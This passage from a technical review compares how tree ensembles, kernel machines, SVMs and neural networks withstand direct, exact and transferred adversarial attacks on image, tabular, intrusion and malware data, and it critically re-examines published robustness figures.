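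The tree models' detection rates barely changed. At the largest setting, which multiplies or divides a typical feature by about five, the forest still detected 100.0% of attack connections and the boosted trees 99.9%. A transformer network detected 98.8% and a convolutional network 96.7%. In the Ethereum experiment, by contrast, changing a single feature by 1% had severely degraded a forest's performance.

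Several differences between the studies could explain this. Zaro let the attacker change only features under the sender's control, not those that describe the victim's replies. He suggests, but has not verified, that many of the trees' tests use the protected features. He also rounded whole-number features after each change, so a count of zero usually returned to zero after a small change. This would prevent many values from crossing a threshold together, as may have happened with the Ethereum values. Finally, he removed duplicate records before splitting the data, so the detectors could not succeed by finding exact copies.

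The control and the Ethereum experiments share a weakness. Changing features independently can break the arithmetic that links them, so that bytes per second, for example, no longer equals total bytes divided by duration. Across Zaro's perturbations, an average of 74% to 93% of the altered connections violated such a relation. Changing a timestamp without changing the block number likewise produces an impossible record. Zaro recomputed the linked features for the gradient-based and query-based attacks and found that this made little difference to the forest. Nobody did the equivalent for the Ethereum timestamps in the first dataset.

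Forests can also do badly on network traffic. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a forest's performance collapsed at the smallest of three perturbation sizes and hardly changed when the perturbation grew tenfold, while the performance of two neural networks fell roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size. The perturbations came from PGD, the iterated gradient attack, rather than from a fixed rule. But the sudden collapse resembles what the 1% change did to the Ethereum forest, and the ranking is the opposite of Zaro's.

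## Experiments that attack each classifier directly

A forest that withstands perturbations made by a fixed rule may still fail when an attacker searches for the one that hurts it most. A direct attack runs this search separately for each classifier, so a classifier is less likely to look robust just because the perturbation suited a different model. The comparison is fair only if the attacks are equally strong. Attackers usually follow gradients against neural networks and kernel machines, and gradients can mislead them, but they can find the exact smallest perturbation that fools a tree ensemble.

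### Kernel machines against neural networks

Yadav and colleagues attacked kernel machines and neural networks on five image collections and three tables of records. Most of their results are for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They trained kernel machines with squared error (kernel ridge regression), the SVM's hinge loss and the logistic loss. The neural networks were a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. For each type of model, the team kept the version that was most accurate on unaltered data, so it did not select the kernel machines for robustness.

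The team attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD and with one component of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. That component also follows the gradient but adjusts its own step size. The team reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. The kernel machines led by up to 40 percentage points on ten-class tasks and up to 70 on two-class tasks. The 70-point gap was between a logistic kernel machine and the fully connected network in distinguishing T-shirts from bags, with changes of up to 20/255 per pixel.

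The paper's appendix contains enough figures to compare several models at the same budgets. This table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent:

| Model | FashionMNIST, unaltered | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, unaltered | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, Laplacian kernel | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Logistic, Laplacian kernel | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
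| SVM, Laplacian kernel | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On FashionMNIST, all four kernel machines are far more accurate under attack than both networks. On KMNIST at 8/255, both networks beat all four kernel machines, and the WideResNet leads by eight points. The kernel machines with a Laplacian kernel overtake the networks only at the larger budget. The figures from Yadav and colleagues support the claim that kernel machines lose accuracy more slowly as the budget grows, but not their broader claim that kernel machines are consistently more robust than ordinarily trained networks.

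They also compared kernel machines with adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, with perturbations of up to 40/255, a logistic kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel and no adversarial training kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%. However, this limit was two and a half times the 16/255 used to train the networks. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation avoids having to choose a limit. For the typical KMNIST image, that perturbation was nearly twice as large for the kernel machine as for either network.

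Although robust, the logistic kernel machines were less accurate than almost all the other models on unaltered images. But training a kernel machine on ten classes took only about 30 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for an adversarially trained fully connected network. The team also devised a form of adversarial training for kernel machines, which made them even more robust but took about a day.

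### How gradients can mislead an attacker

All these figures depend on the attacks having worked. Gradient masking is the main way in which such comparisons go wrong, because the model with the least useful gradients will appear to be the most robust. One check is to repeat the attack without using the model's gradient. Yadav and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which picks a random vector Δ of +1s and −1s, measures the loss L a small distance α to either side of the input, and estimates the gradient as

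ĝ = [L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / (2α) · Δ.

SPSA averaged its gradient estimate over 16 random vectors, or 32 for the logistic machines. This estimate is cruder than the true gradient that PGD uses, so SPSA should do less damage. If it does more damage, the true gradient was misleading.

The check showed that one of their models, a random feature classifier, was much less robust than its PGD result suggested. This type of classifier approximates a kernel machine using a fixed number of randomly chosen functions of the input. With a Laplacian kernel, it kept 81.1% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at 20/255, which would put it ahead of every model in the table above, but only 8.6% under SPSA, slightly below chance. The team attributes this gap to the very large random frequencies that the approximation draws for a Laplacian kernel. The Gaussian version draws fewer of these and did not show the gap.

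For the other models, SPSA did less damage than PGD, but this is too little evidence for Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that no masking occurred. On KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left the Laplacian SVM with 69.2% accuracy, while PGD left it with 11.4%. An attack this weak would reveal only severe masking. SPSA also measures differences in the same loss that PGD climbs, so both attacks will fail if a model is so confident that its loss is flat to the precision of the computer. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the 73.4% result is surprising enough to need a check that doesn't use the loss, such as an attack that observes only labels. The published SPSA figures for that type of model cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, although the team says it ran the check on all three.

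Comparing a single-step attack with an iterated one can also reveal a problem, because many small steps should do at least as much damage as one large step within the same budget. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, a July 2026 preprint, reports the expected order for logistic regression on handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.05, the iterated attack PGD left 31.9% accuracy and the single-step attack FGSM left 34.8%. For a linear SVM at 0.02, the order was reversed. FGSM left 54.3%, while PGD left 55.6% or 78.0%, depending on which part of the paper is used.

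The result shows that this PGD attack was not finding the worst perturbation, and it is not evidence that linear SVMs resist iterated attacks. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* suggests that the attack stalls once an input has crossed the boundary, because the gradient of the hinge loss can vanish or oscillate there. But stalling there would not help the classifier, since an input across the boundary is already misclassified.

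Researchers can also check a direct attack by allowing perturbations so large that it should succeed on every input, or by trying adversarial examples built on another model. If accuracy stays high despite the large perturbations, or if the other model's examples lower it more than the direct attack does, the direct attack has probably failed.

### Why earlier work found kernel SVMs fragile

A 2021 thesis by T. T. Wang, which Yadav and colleagues cite, found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. The choice of kernel makes a large difference, which helps reconcile the two results. The Gaussian kernel, which is the RBF kernel described earlier, depends on the square of the distance between two inputs. The Laplacian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), depends on the distance itself, so it has a sharp peak where the inputs are equal. On FashionMNIST at 8/255, the Laplacian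 SVM kept 69.1% accuracy and the Gaussian SVM 50.7%, though they were equally accurate on unaltered images.

Yadav and colleagues also tested kernels between these two in smoothness. Smoother kernels were less robust on three of the four datasets they tried, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. They also varied the length scale σ, the distance over which similarity fades. With a Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally lowered accuracy on unaltered images but raised it under strong attacks. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect depended more on the dataset. Han and Rubinstein reported in 2017 that carefully making a Gaussian kernel less smooth made SVMs much harder to evade by gradient descent.

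Yadav and colleagues used only PGD when they varied the length scale, so their experiment cannot distinguish a real gain in robustness from a loss of useful gradients. In the earlier example with two stored points, a kernel that faded faster reduced the gradient at the input almost to zero without moving the boundary.

Tuning can also raise accuracy on unaltered images while lowering it under attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a Gaussian kernel machine had 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 34.4% at 8/255. Turning it into a recursive feature machine, which learns how to scale the input, raised the first figure to 82.5% and lowered the second to 21.3%. The recursive machine was still more accurate at 2/255 but less accurate at 4/255. To choose between them, a defender would need to know how much attackers can alter an image.

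### Replacing the linear model in a malware detector

Every model in the kernel study had a gradient for the attacker to follow, although one model's was misleading. Comparing models becomes hard when one has no gradient, as an Android malware study shows. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2017), Abaid, Kaafar and Jha rebuilt DREBIN, a malware detector based on a linear SVM, then replaced the SVM with logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. DREBIN represents an app as a long list of ones and zeros that record whether the app has each permission, network address, system call and so on.

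The attacker builds a copy of the detector from whatever is known about it. They then remove the app features that the copy most strongly associates with malware and add those it most strongly associates with benign apps. In the main comparison, the attacker could add any feature but remove only those that a programmer can disguise, such as system calls and network addresses. Abaid and colleagues made these changes to the lists of ones and zeros that represent each app's features, and rewrote only one actual app, a real piece of malware. It evaded the SVM after they had disguised 15 features, and its functions still worked.

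The experiment tested eight attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data, the feature set and the algorithm. It used 1,010 malicious apps that the SVM had detected, so the SVM's detection rate before the attack was 100%. Each row of this table covers two attackers, one who knows the algorithm and one who doesn't.

| What the attacker knows | SVM's detection rate after the attack | Random forest |
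|---|---|---|
| Training data and feature set | 0% | Largest fall |
| Feature set only | 0% | Smaller fall |
| Training data only | 0% | Almost no fall |
| Neither | 12% | Little or no fall, 78% at worst |

The ability to add features mattered more than knowledge of the algorithm, which made little difference. An attacker who had the training data but not the feature set, and who could only remove features, reduced the SVM's detection rate to 55% instead of 0%. Logistic regression was almost as vulnerable as the SVM. An attacker who knew nothing reduced the neural network's detection rate to about 23%, which is not much better for the defender than the SVM's 12%.

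Abaid and colleagues conclude that replacing the SVM with a forest greatly improves resilience, but their attack on the forest was weaker. A linear model's weights show both how much a feature matters and which class it favours, so removing the features with the largest positive weights is close to the best possible attack. A forest has no such weights, its usual importance scores show only how much a feature matters, and each feature's effect depends on the others. The team did not attack the neural network directly because, they argued, its features have no weights that an attacker could read. But gradient attacks on networks were already well known and would have ranked the features for each app.

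The forest also detected too little malware even before any attack. When trained on the original data, of which less than 5% was malware, it detected only 4% of malicious apps. Balancing the data raised this to 50%, compared with 92% for the rebuilt SVM. The forest is therefore a poor replacement, however well it keeps its detections under attack.

### Finding the smallest evasion of a tree ensemble

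Kantchelian and colleagues removed the doubt about weak attacks on forests by turning the search for adversarial examples into a mixed integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly, though this may take a long time.

The five-tree forest from the earlier example shows how this works. The transaction has x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5, and four trees switch to benign when x₁ passes 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. Suppose that the fifth tree switches when x₂ falls below 0.45. The program has one variable for each test, with the value 1 if the altered input has crossed that threshold and 0 if it hasn't:

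- The variables u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ stand for the thresholds on x₁, and v for the threshold on x₂.
- The constraints u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ ≥ u₄ keep the answers consistent, since x₁ cannot pass 0.60 without passing 0.40.
- The constraint u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + v ≥ 3 requires a majority for benign.
- The objective is to minimise the size of the perturbation that these crossings require.

An attacker who changes only x₁ must shift it by just over 0.40 to get three benign votes. The solver would find that raising x₁ by just over 0.20 and lowering x₂ by just over 0.05 gives the same result, which halves the perturbation needed under an L∞ budget. A test that changes one feature at a time would miss this combination and make the forest look twice as robust as it is.

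This small forest divides the plane into ten boxes, few enough to check by hand. With 784 pixels and ten thresholds on each, there would be 11⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so the solver has to rule out most combinations without trying them. When it finishes, its answer is the true minimum. Unlike a failed gradient attack, the solver can also prove that an input has no adversarial example. As *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out, none exists if the solver reports that the constraints cannot all hold.

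Kantchelian and colleagues found that both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to evade on handwritten digits. The forest's apparent strength against the malware attackers therefore does not show how well it would withstand an exact attack. Adding adversarial examples to the training data in every round of boosting did not lower the boosted trees' accuracy on unaltered digits.

### Training trees for the worst case

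*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) changes the tree-building procedure instead of adding adversarial examples to the training data. The ordinary procedure picks the threshold that best separates the training examples. The robust version picks the threshold that best separates them after an attacker has moved each one, within the budget, in whichever direction does the most harm.

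In the earlier example, a tree has its threshold at 0.0005, between phishing transactions with a value of 0 and benign ones with values of at least 0.001. An attacker who can change the value by 0.01 can move any of the zeros across that threshold, so the robust procedure gives the split a poor score. It gives a better score to a feature with a wider gap between the classes, even if that feature separates the unaltered data less well. Chen and colleagues built their method into XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and published it with an implementation of the exact attack, so anyone can measure the true minimum for the trees it produces.

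Finding the worst case for a whole ensemble is harder than for one split. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed that it is easy for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump depends on one feature, so the ensemble's score is a sum of separate terms, F(x) = Σⱼ Fⱼ(xⱼ). If each feature can move by up to ε, the lowest score the attacker can reach is

Σⱼ min Fⱼ(xⱼ + δⱼ), where each |δⱼ| ≤ ε.

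Finding the minimum for each feature requires checking only the thresholds within ε of its value, and the training procedure can use the total directly. For deeper trees, adding up the worst case of each tree gives a score that may be too pessimistic, since one perturbation cannot always be the worst for every tree. If the label stays the same under that score, no perturbation within the budget used in the calculation can change it, but the guarantee does not extend to larger budgets.

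### Attacks that see only the labels

Exact attacks need the full model, but an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels can still search for the boundary. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack for tabular data. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the prediction, then makes increasingly large random changes, mostly to the most influential features, until the label changes. Next, it repeatedly halves the gap between the last input that kept the original label and the first that didn't. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

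This procedure works on any classifier and needs no gradient, so it should allow a fair comparison between classifier families. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on credit card approvals, forest cover types, and three smaller datasets.

| Model | Credit approval | Forest cover | Three smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 95.7 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Random forest | 95.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
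| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 95.8 | 96.4 | 100 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 96.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | 97.4 | 95.7 | 100 |
| TabPFN, a network pretrained for tables | 96.8 | 95.4 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, a language model tuned on each table | 97.6 | 95.5 | 100 |

The differences are too small to rank the classifiers, and the order changes between datasets. The decision tree was the hardest to fool on credit approvals and the easiest on forest cover. Kazoom and colleagues conclude that all these models are highly vulnerable, but they do not report how large the perturbations were. Without those sizes, the result mainly shows that the attack can change the predicted label. Large enough perturbations would fool almost any classifier.

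Some of the attacks counted as successes may not have caused errors. One of the smaller datasets, Balance-Scale, describes the weights on a pair of scales and their distances from the centre, and the label is the way the scales tip. Increasing a weight can change the correct label, and a classifier is then right to change its prediction.

The success of an earlier attack, also query-based, varied much more between classifier families. According to figures that Kazoom and colleagues reproduce from Agarwal and Ratha (2021), it succeeded on credit approvals against 32% of inputs for a decision tree, 55% for nearest neighbours, 60% for logistic regression, 61% for a deep neural network and 86% for a linear SVM. The newer attack fooled the tree on 96% of inputs. The tree may therefore have resisted the older attack better because that attack handled step-shaped boundaries poorly, although the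 newer attack may also have made larger changes.

### Whether the ranking carries over to other data

Yadav and colleagues tested their own ranking on tabular data, using an attack that changes records but tries to keep them valid, for example by keeping whole-number features whole. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered records, then under attack with budgets of 0.01 and 0.075.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
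|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.8, 42.0, 31.5 | 92.6, 31.1, 32.2 | 95.2, 63.5, 41.8 |
| Bank marketing | 87.8, 84.3, 64.6 | 89.7, 85.7, 85.9 | 89.7, 75.0, 70.8 |
| Adult | 84.3, 64.2, 60.0 | 72.4, 51.2, 40.0 | 80.8, 38.0, 30.4 |

A different model did best under attack on each dataset. Yadav and colleagues name Adult as the only dataset on which kernel machines were less robust than the network, but the results on the other two were mixed. At the smaller attack budget, the network beat kernel ridge regression on phishing websites and the recursive feature machine on bank marketing.

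The measured accuracy of kernel ridge regression sometimes rises with the attack budget, so these figures need to be read with care. True robust accuracy can't rise, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a perturbation that a smaller budget allows. The team counted only records that still satisfied the validity rules after the attack, so the figures for different budgets and models may cover different records.

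The ranking also weakens on more complex images. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, but by no more than about four points. LeNet matched the kernel machines under L2 attacks and did better under L∞ attacks. The strongest evidence for kernel machines therefore comes from small grey-scale images and large attack budgets.

None of these studies establishes where trees rank in the order. Yadav and colleagues left them out and suggest a comparison with boosted trees as future work. That comparison would have to account for how the attacks differ. An exact attack on a tree ensemble finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds, whereas PGD on a network or a kernel machine may find one that is larger than necessary. If both attacks found perturbations of the same size, the tree ensemble would be at least as robust as the other model.

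## Experiments that carry attacks from one classifier to another

To test whether an attacker with a different model could do as much damage as a direct attack, researchers build adversarial examples on each of several models and try every set on every model. They arrange the results in a table, with a row for each surrogate (the model used to build the examples) and a column for each target (the model attacked). The diagonal cells, where surrogate and target are the same model, show the results of direct attacks.

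### Reading a transfer table

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) made tables of this kind for nine classifiers of tabular records. The excerpt below is for a dataset of loan applications. STG and VIME are neural networks designed for tables. TabPFNv2 is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes up to 10,000 labelled records as input along with the record to classify, so it needs no training on a new task. Each cell gives the target's recall on the class of interest, in per cent, so a low figure means a successful attack.

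| Attack built on | STG | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| STG | 52.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| VIME | 62.1 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Random forest | 63.8 | 53.4 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 |
| XGBoost | 63.8 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 |

Each row of the table is a surrogate, and each column is a target. VIME is the best surrogate, and STG is both the hardest target and the worst surrogate. Transfer is far from symmetrical. Attacks built on VIME reduce the forest's recall from 64.6% to 6.5%, but attacks built on the forest reduce VIME's only from 67.1% to 53.4%.

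The lowest figure in a column should be on the diagonal, because a direct attacker could always use an example built on another model. The forest, whose recall is 27.5% under direct attack, is an exception, probably because that attack was weak. It has a gradient stage followed by a search, and only the search works on a forest. Anyone who looked only at the diagonal would overestimate the forest's robust recall more than fourfold.

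Djilani and colleagues also tested the nine classifiers on phishing web addresses and intensive-care patient records, for a total of 27 combinations of classifier and dataset. The direct attack did the most damage in 23 of them.

### The same algorithm with different training data

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues compared a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and nearest neighbours on handwritten digits. They first tested whether attacks transfer between models that differ only in their training data. For each algorithm, they trained five models on separate sets of 10,000 images. They built 10,000 adversarial examples against each model, with perturbations strong enough to fool it almost every time.

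Attacks built on one logistic regression fooled another more than 94% of the time, and attacks built on one neural network fooled another at least 49% of the time. SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were harder to fool with examples built on a model of the same type. The logistic regression result fits the gradient analysis, since logistic regressions trained on similar data will have similar weights. Papernot and colleagues suggest that trees and nearest neighbours resist because they have no gradient. Trees may also resist because a perturbation only has to cross the thresholds of the tree under attack, and a tree trained on other images has different thresholds.

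Djilani and colleagues ran a similar test on TabPFNv2 by varying the labelled records that the attacker's copy could read. The attacker's copy had the same weights as the target, so any loss of transfer came from the records alone. This table gives the target's recall:

| Records available to the attacker's copy | Loans | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6 | 70.5 |
| A tenth of the target's records | 46.0 | 36.9 |
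| Other records from the same source | 32.6 | 35.4 |
| Exactly the target's records | 9.2 | 30.8 |

Keeping the records secret would protect the loan classifier considerably but the hospital classifier only a little. An attacker who collects similar loan records can still reduce the loan classifier's recall by almost half.

### Five algorithms and a vote

To test attacks between different algorithms, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images. They added an ensemble that outputs the most common label among the five models. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on the surrogate, and the neural network was the most resistant, at 0.8% to 38%. Nearest neighbours also resisted attacks from other algorithms, while logistic regression, the SVM and the ensemble were considerably more vulnerable.

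The tree's errors rule out the idea that lacking a gradient protects a classifier against perturbations built on another model.

Logistic regression was a strong surrogate. Its adversarial examples fooled the SVM 91% of the time, the tree 87% and the ensemble 44%. At least 78% of the examples must have fooled both the SVM and the tree, yet the ensemble, which included both, was fooled much less often. This may be partly because there are ten possible labels, and models that choose different wrong labels do not form a majority. The network and nearest neighbours probably also both voted correctly in many cases.

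The rows of this table are not fully comparable. Papernot and colleagues adjusted most of the attacks to an average perturbation of 11.5%, measured by the sum of the changes to all pixels. They could not adjust the attack on the tree, and its perturbations averaged only 1.05%. The low transfer from the tree may therefore be due to smaller perturbations as well as different weaknesses.

The network's resistance is also uncertain. If the range of 0.8% to 38% covers its whole column, even the direct attack fooled it on at most 38% of images. That attack, FGSM with a limit of 0.25 per pixel, had caused an error rate of 89.4% in Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network. Under an iterated attack, the network might have ranked very differently.

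### Testing gradient size and alignment

According to the first-order analysis, large gradients make a target easier to damage, and an attack transfers better when the gradients of the surrogate and the target align. Demontis and colleagues tested both predictions on images of the digits 8 and 9 and on Android malware. They trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of each of six algorithms: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression, a neural network and a random forest. In the digit experiment, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the procedure on ten random splits.

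For each of the five algorithms with a usable gradient, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack than the weakly regularised one. All the p-values were below 0.01. With ten repetitions, this means the result was the same every time, because one exception would have raised the p-value to 0.02. As the team had warned, gradient size did not predict how the algorithms ranked in vulnerability. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

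The better the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the more the perturbation built on the surrogate resembled the one built on the target. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the errors caused by the transfer attack to those caused by the direct attack, and both correlations were statistically significant. Alignment is quick to compute because it requires no attack, but it predicts the transfer attack's effect only relative to the direct attack's.

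Strongly regularised surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. This held for every algorithm in all ten repetitions on digits, and in at least nine of ten on malware. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth, or 1,180 images, made little difference. Linear surrogates did well on average, but half of the twelve targets were also linear, so the average is a poor guide for attacking a neural network.

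Random forests were robust in one of the two tasks but vulnerable in the other, digit recognition, where small perturbations built on most other models fooled them. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack flipped the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A similar threshold just above zero may explain the Ethereum results on value. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through the tree.

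In the malware experiments, the attacker could add at most 30 of the classifiers' 5,000 features to an app. So few changes are unlikely to affect every tree in a forest, and the forests were much more robust than they were on digits. The two attack budgets led to opposite conclusions about the robustness of forests, so testing only one would have been misleading.

### Attacks that work in only one direction

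Charles and colleagues tested one-way transfer on a larger scale, with 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen digits. They built 1,000 adversarial examples on each model at every budget from 0.01 to 0.40 per pixel, and compared them with random perturbations within the same limit. The SVMs were most vulnerable to attacks built on other SVMs, but attacks built on networks also harmed them much more than random noise did. Attacks built on SVMs were only slightly better than noise at fooling networks.

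Their theory shows how this can happen. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the region a network labels A is convex, with one training example, a, inside it and another, b, outside. Then moving far enough in the direction from a to b leads out of the region from any starting point. If a path in that direction from some point in the region never left it, convexity would mean that the path from a never left either, but that path goes through b, which is outside.

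A two-class linear classifier also has convex regions, so the same direction fools any such classifier that labels a and b correctly. But moving an input along an SVM's weight vector may never take it out of the network's region.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that attacks failed to transfer in one direction, on the digits 3 and 8, but they attribute this to the size of the perturbations. Their attack picks a pixel at random, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the classifier's score moves towards the wrong label. It stops as soon as the label flips, which took a median of 903 steps for the linear SVM, 1,699 for the RBF SVM and 1,911 for the network. Attacks built on the linear SVM therefore produced smaller perturbations, which had little effect on the other two classifiers.

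This explanation probably doesn't apply to the experiment by Charles and colleagues. They ran each attack for 40 steps to raise the loss, instead of stopping at the boundary, and used the same per-pixel limit for both kinds of surrogate. Transfer from linear models to networks can apparently fail because the perturbation is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. An attacker can fix the first problem by continuing past the surrogate's boundary, but the second requires a different surrogate.

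As described earlier, when Izmailov and colleagues cut the 784 pixels to 17, the linear SVM went from the easiest of the three classifiers to fool to the most resistant against stronger attacks. They made the cut in two stages, and only the second had this effect. The first removed the pixels that hardly vary, leaving 298, and barely changed the error rates under attack.

With 17 pixels, an attacker has far fewer small changes to add up in a linear score. Izmailov and colleagues also report that with fewer features, the nonlinear models became more fragile relative to the linear one, but they don't explain why.

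Pruning did not make the classifiers safe. In the most closely examined case, with 17 pixels and the largest budget, the error rate on 3s rose from 3.4% to 93%. The error rate on 8s rose less because the attack shifted the 8s less from their usual pixel values. Resistance therefore varied by class as well as by algorithm.

### Other architectures and hand-crafted features

Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk reported in 2021 that attacks transfer well within a family of network architectures but poorly between families, such as from convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) summarises this finding. Newer results on adversarially trained networks, described earlier from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* and *Defense That Attacks*, suggest that the training method can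 matter as much as the family. A defender therefore can't rely on replacing a convolutional network with a transformer to stop attacks from transferring.

Hsain and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to classifiers that do not take pixels as input. These classifiers instead receive a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions within each cell of the picture. HOG discards much of the detail in the image, so it might also discard an attack. The team built FGSM and PGD attacks on one convolutional network, VGG16, using CIFAR-10 photographs. They tried these attacks on nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a small neural network, with eight HOG settings.

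With a limit of 4/255 per pixel, FGSM reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. With a limit of 8/255, the loss for the RBF SVM reached 82%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-crafted features provide no inherent defence. However, they measured accuracy on the same images that the classifiers had trained on, and the classifiers did much worse on new images even without an attack. The table compares the two for one histogram setting, in per cent:

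| Classifier | Training images, unaltered | Training images, FGSM at 4/255 | New images, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 | 30.4 | 26.9 |
| Decision tree | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Linear SVM | 42.0 | 27.4 | 41.3 |
| RBF SVM | 74.3 | 31.0 | 33.4 |

Three of the four classifiers did about as well on attacked training images as on new, unattacked images. For nearest neighbours and the RBF SVM, much of the apparent damage may come from the perturbation making a memorised image look new. For example, a training image is its own nearest neighbour until something changes it. The result for the linear SVM is more convincing because it had memorised very little and still lost about a third of its accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of all four classifiers fell to between 13% and 18%, well below their accuracy on new images, so the attack clearly transferred.

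The size of the perturbations is uncertain. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at a stated perturbation limit of 8/255. If no pixel changed by more than 8/255, the similarity for an image of ordinary brightness would be above 0.99. Either they calculated the similarity from something other than the raw pixels, or the perturbations were larger than stated.

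FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of the four classical models and eight histogram settings. On VGG16 itself, however, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy from 98% to 1%, while FGSM reduced it to 18%. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details of the surrogate that are lost in the conversion to a histogram.

These 32 results are not independent, because seven of the eight settings used the same perturbed images. The reversal also isn't specific to classical models. AlexNet, another convolutional network, fell from 90% to 77% under FGSM and only to 83% under PGD. Another possible cause is that FGSM normally changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, while PGD may change some pixels by less. Comparing attacks that have the same average change and are built on several surrogates would help separate these explanations.

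### How far the rankings carry over

Djilani and colleagues repeated the same attacks on three datasets, so their results show how much the effect for each pair of algorithms varies between datasets. This table gives the relative drop in the target's recall, as a percentage calculated from their figures. RLN, TabNet and TabTransformer are also neural networks for tabular data.

| Surrogate and target | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
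|---|---|---|---|
| VIME to forest | 90 | 16 | 14 |
| TabNet to forest | 57 | 9 | 76 |
| XGBoost to forest | 39 | 18 | 32 |
| Forest to XGBoost | 38 | 35 | 10 |
| RLN to TabTransformer | 80 | 85 | 13 |
| TabPFNv2 to VIME | 29 | −1 | 4 |

None of these pairs gives a similar result on all three datasets. The negative figure means that the attack slightly raised VIME's recall, which can happen, according to the first-order analysis, when two models' gradients point in conflicting directions. Model family is also a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. A forest and XGBoost both consist of trees, but on intensive-care records TabNet was a much better surrogate for the forest than XGBoost was. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are the study's two pretrained transformers, but on phishing addresses, attacks built on RLN reduced recall from 97% to 63% for TabPFNv2 and from 97% to 18% for TabICL.

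In the three studies on digits, attacks built on linear models were poor at fooling neural networks, or at least worked less well on them than on simpler models. This may not hold for tabular data. On loan data, attacks built on XGBoost harmed the neural network RLN more than the random forest, reducing RLN's recall from 68% to 30% and the forest's from 65% to 39%.

Attacks often transfer better from one classifier to another than in the reverse direction, on both image and tabular data. Attacks built on other models can also fool decision trees and random forests, as they did in experiments on digits and loans. However, Demontis and colleagues' malware experiment shows that a forest can be protected when the attacker may change only a few features.

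The perturbation budget also affects how clearly results differ between surrogates. Demontis and colleagues saw the advantage of strongly regularised surrogates most clearly at the middle of three perturbation sizes. Hardly any attacks transfer if perturbations are too small, and almost all do if they are very large.

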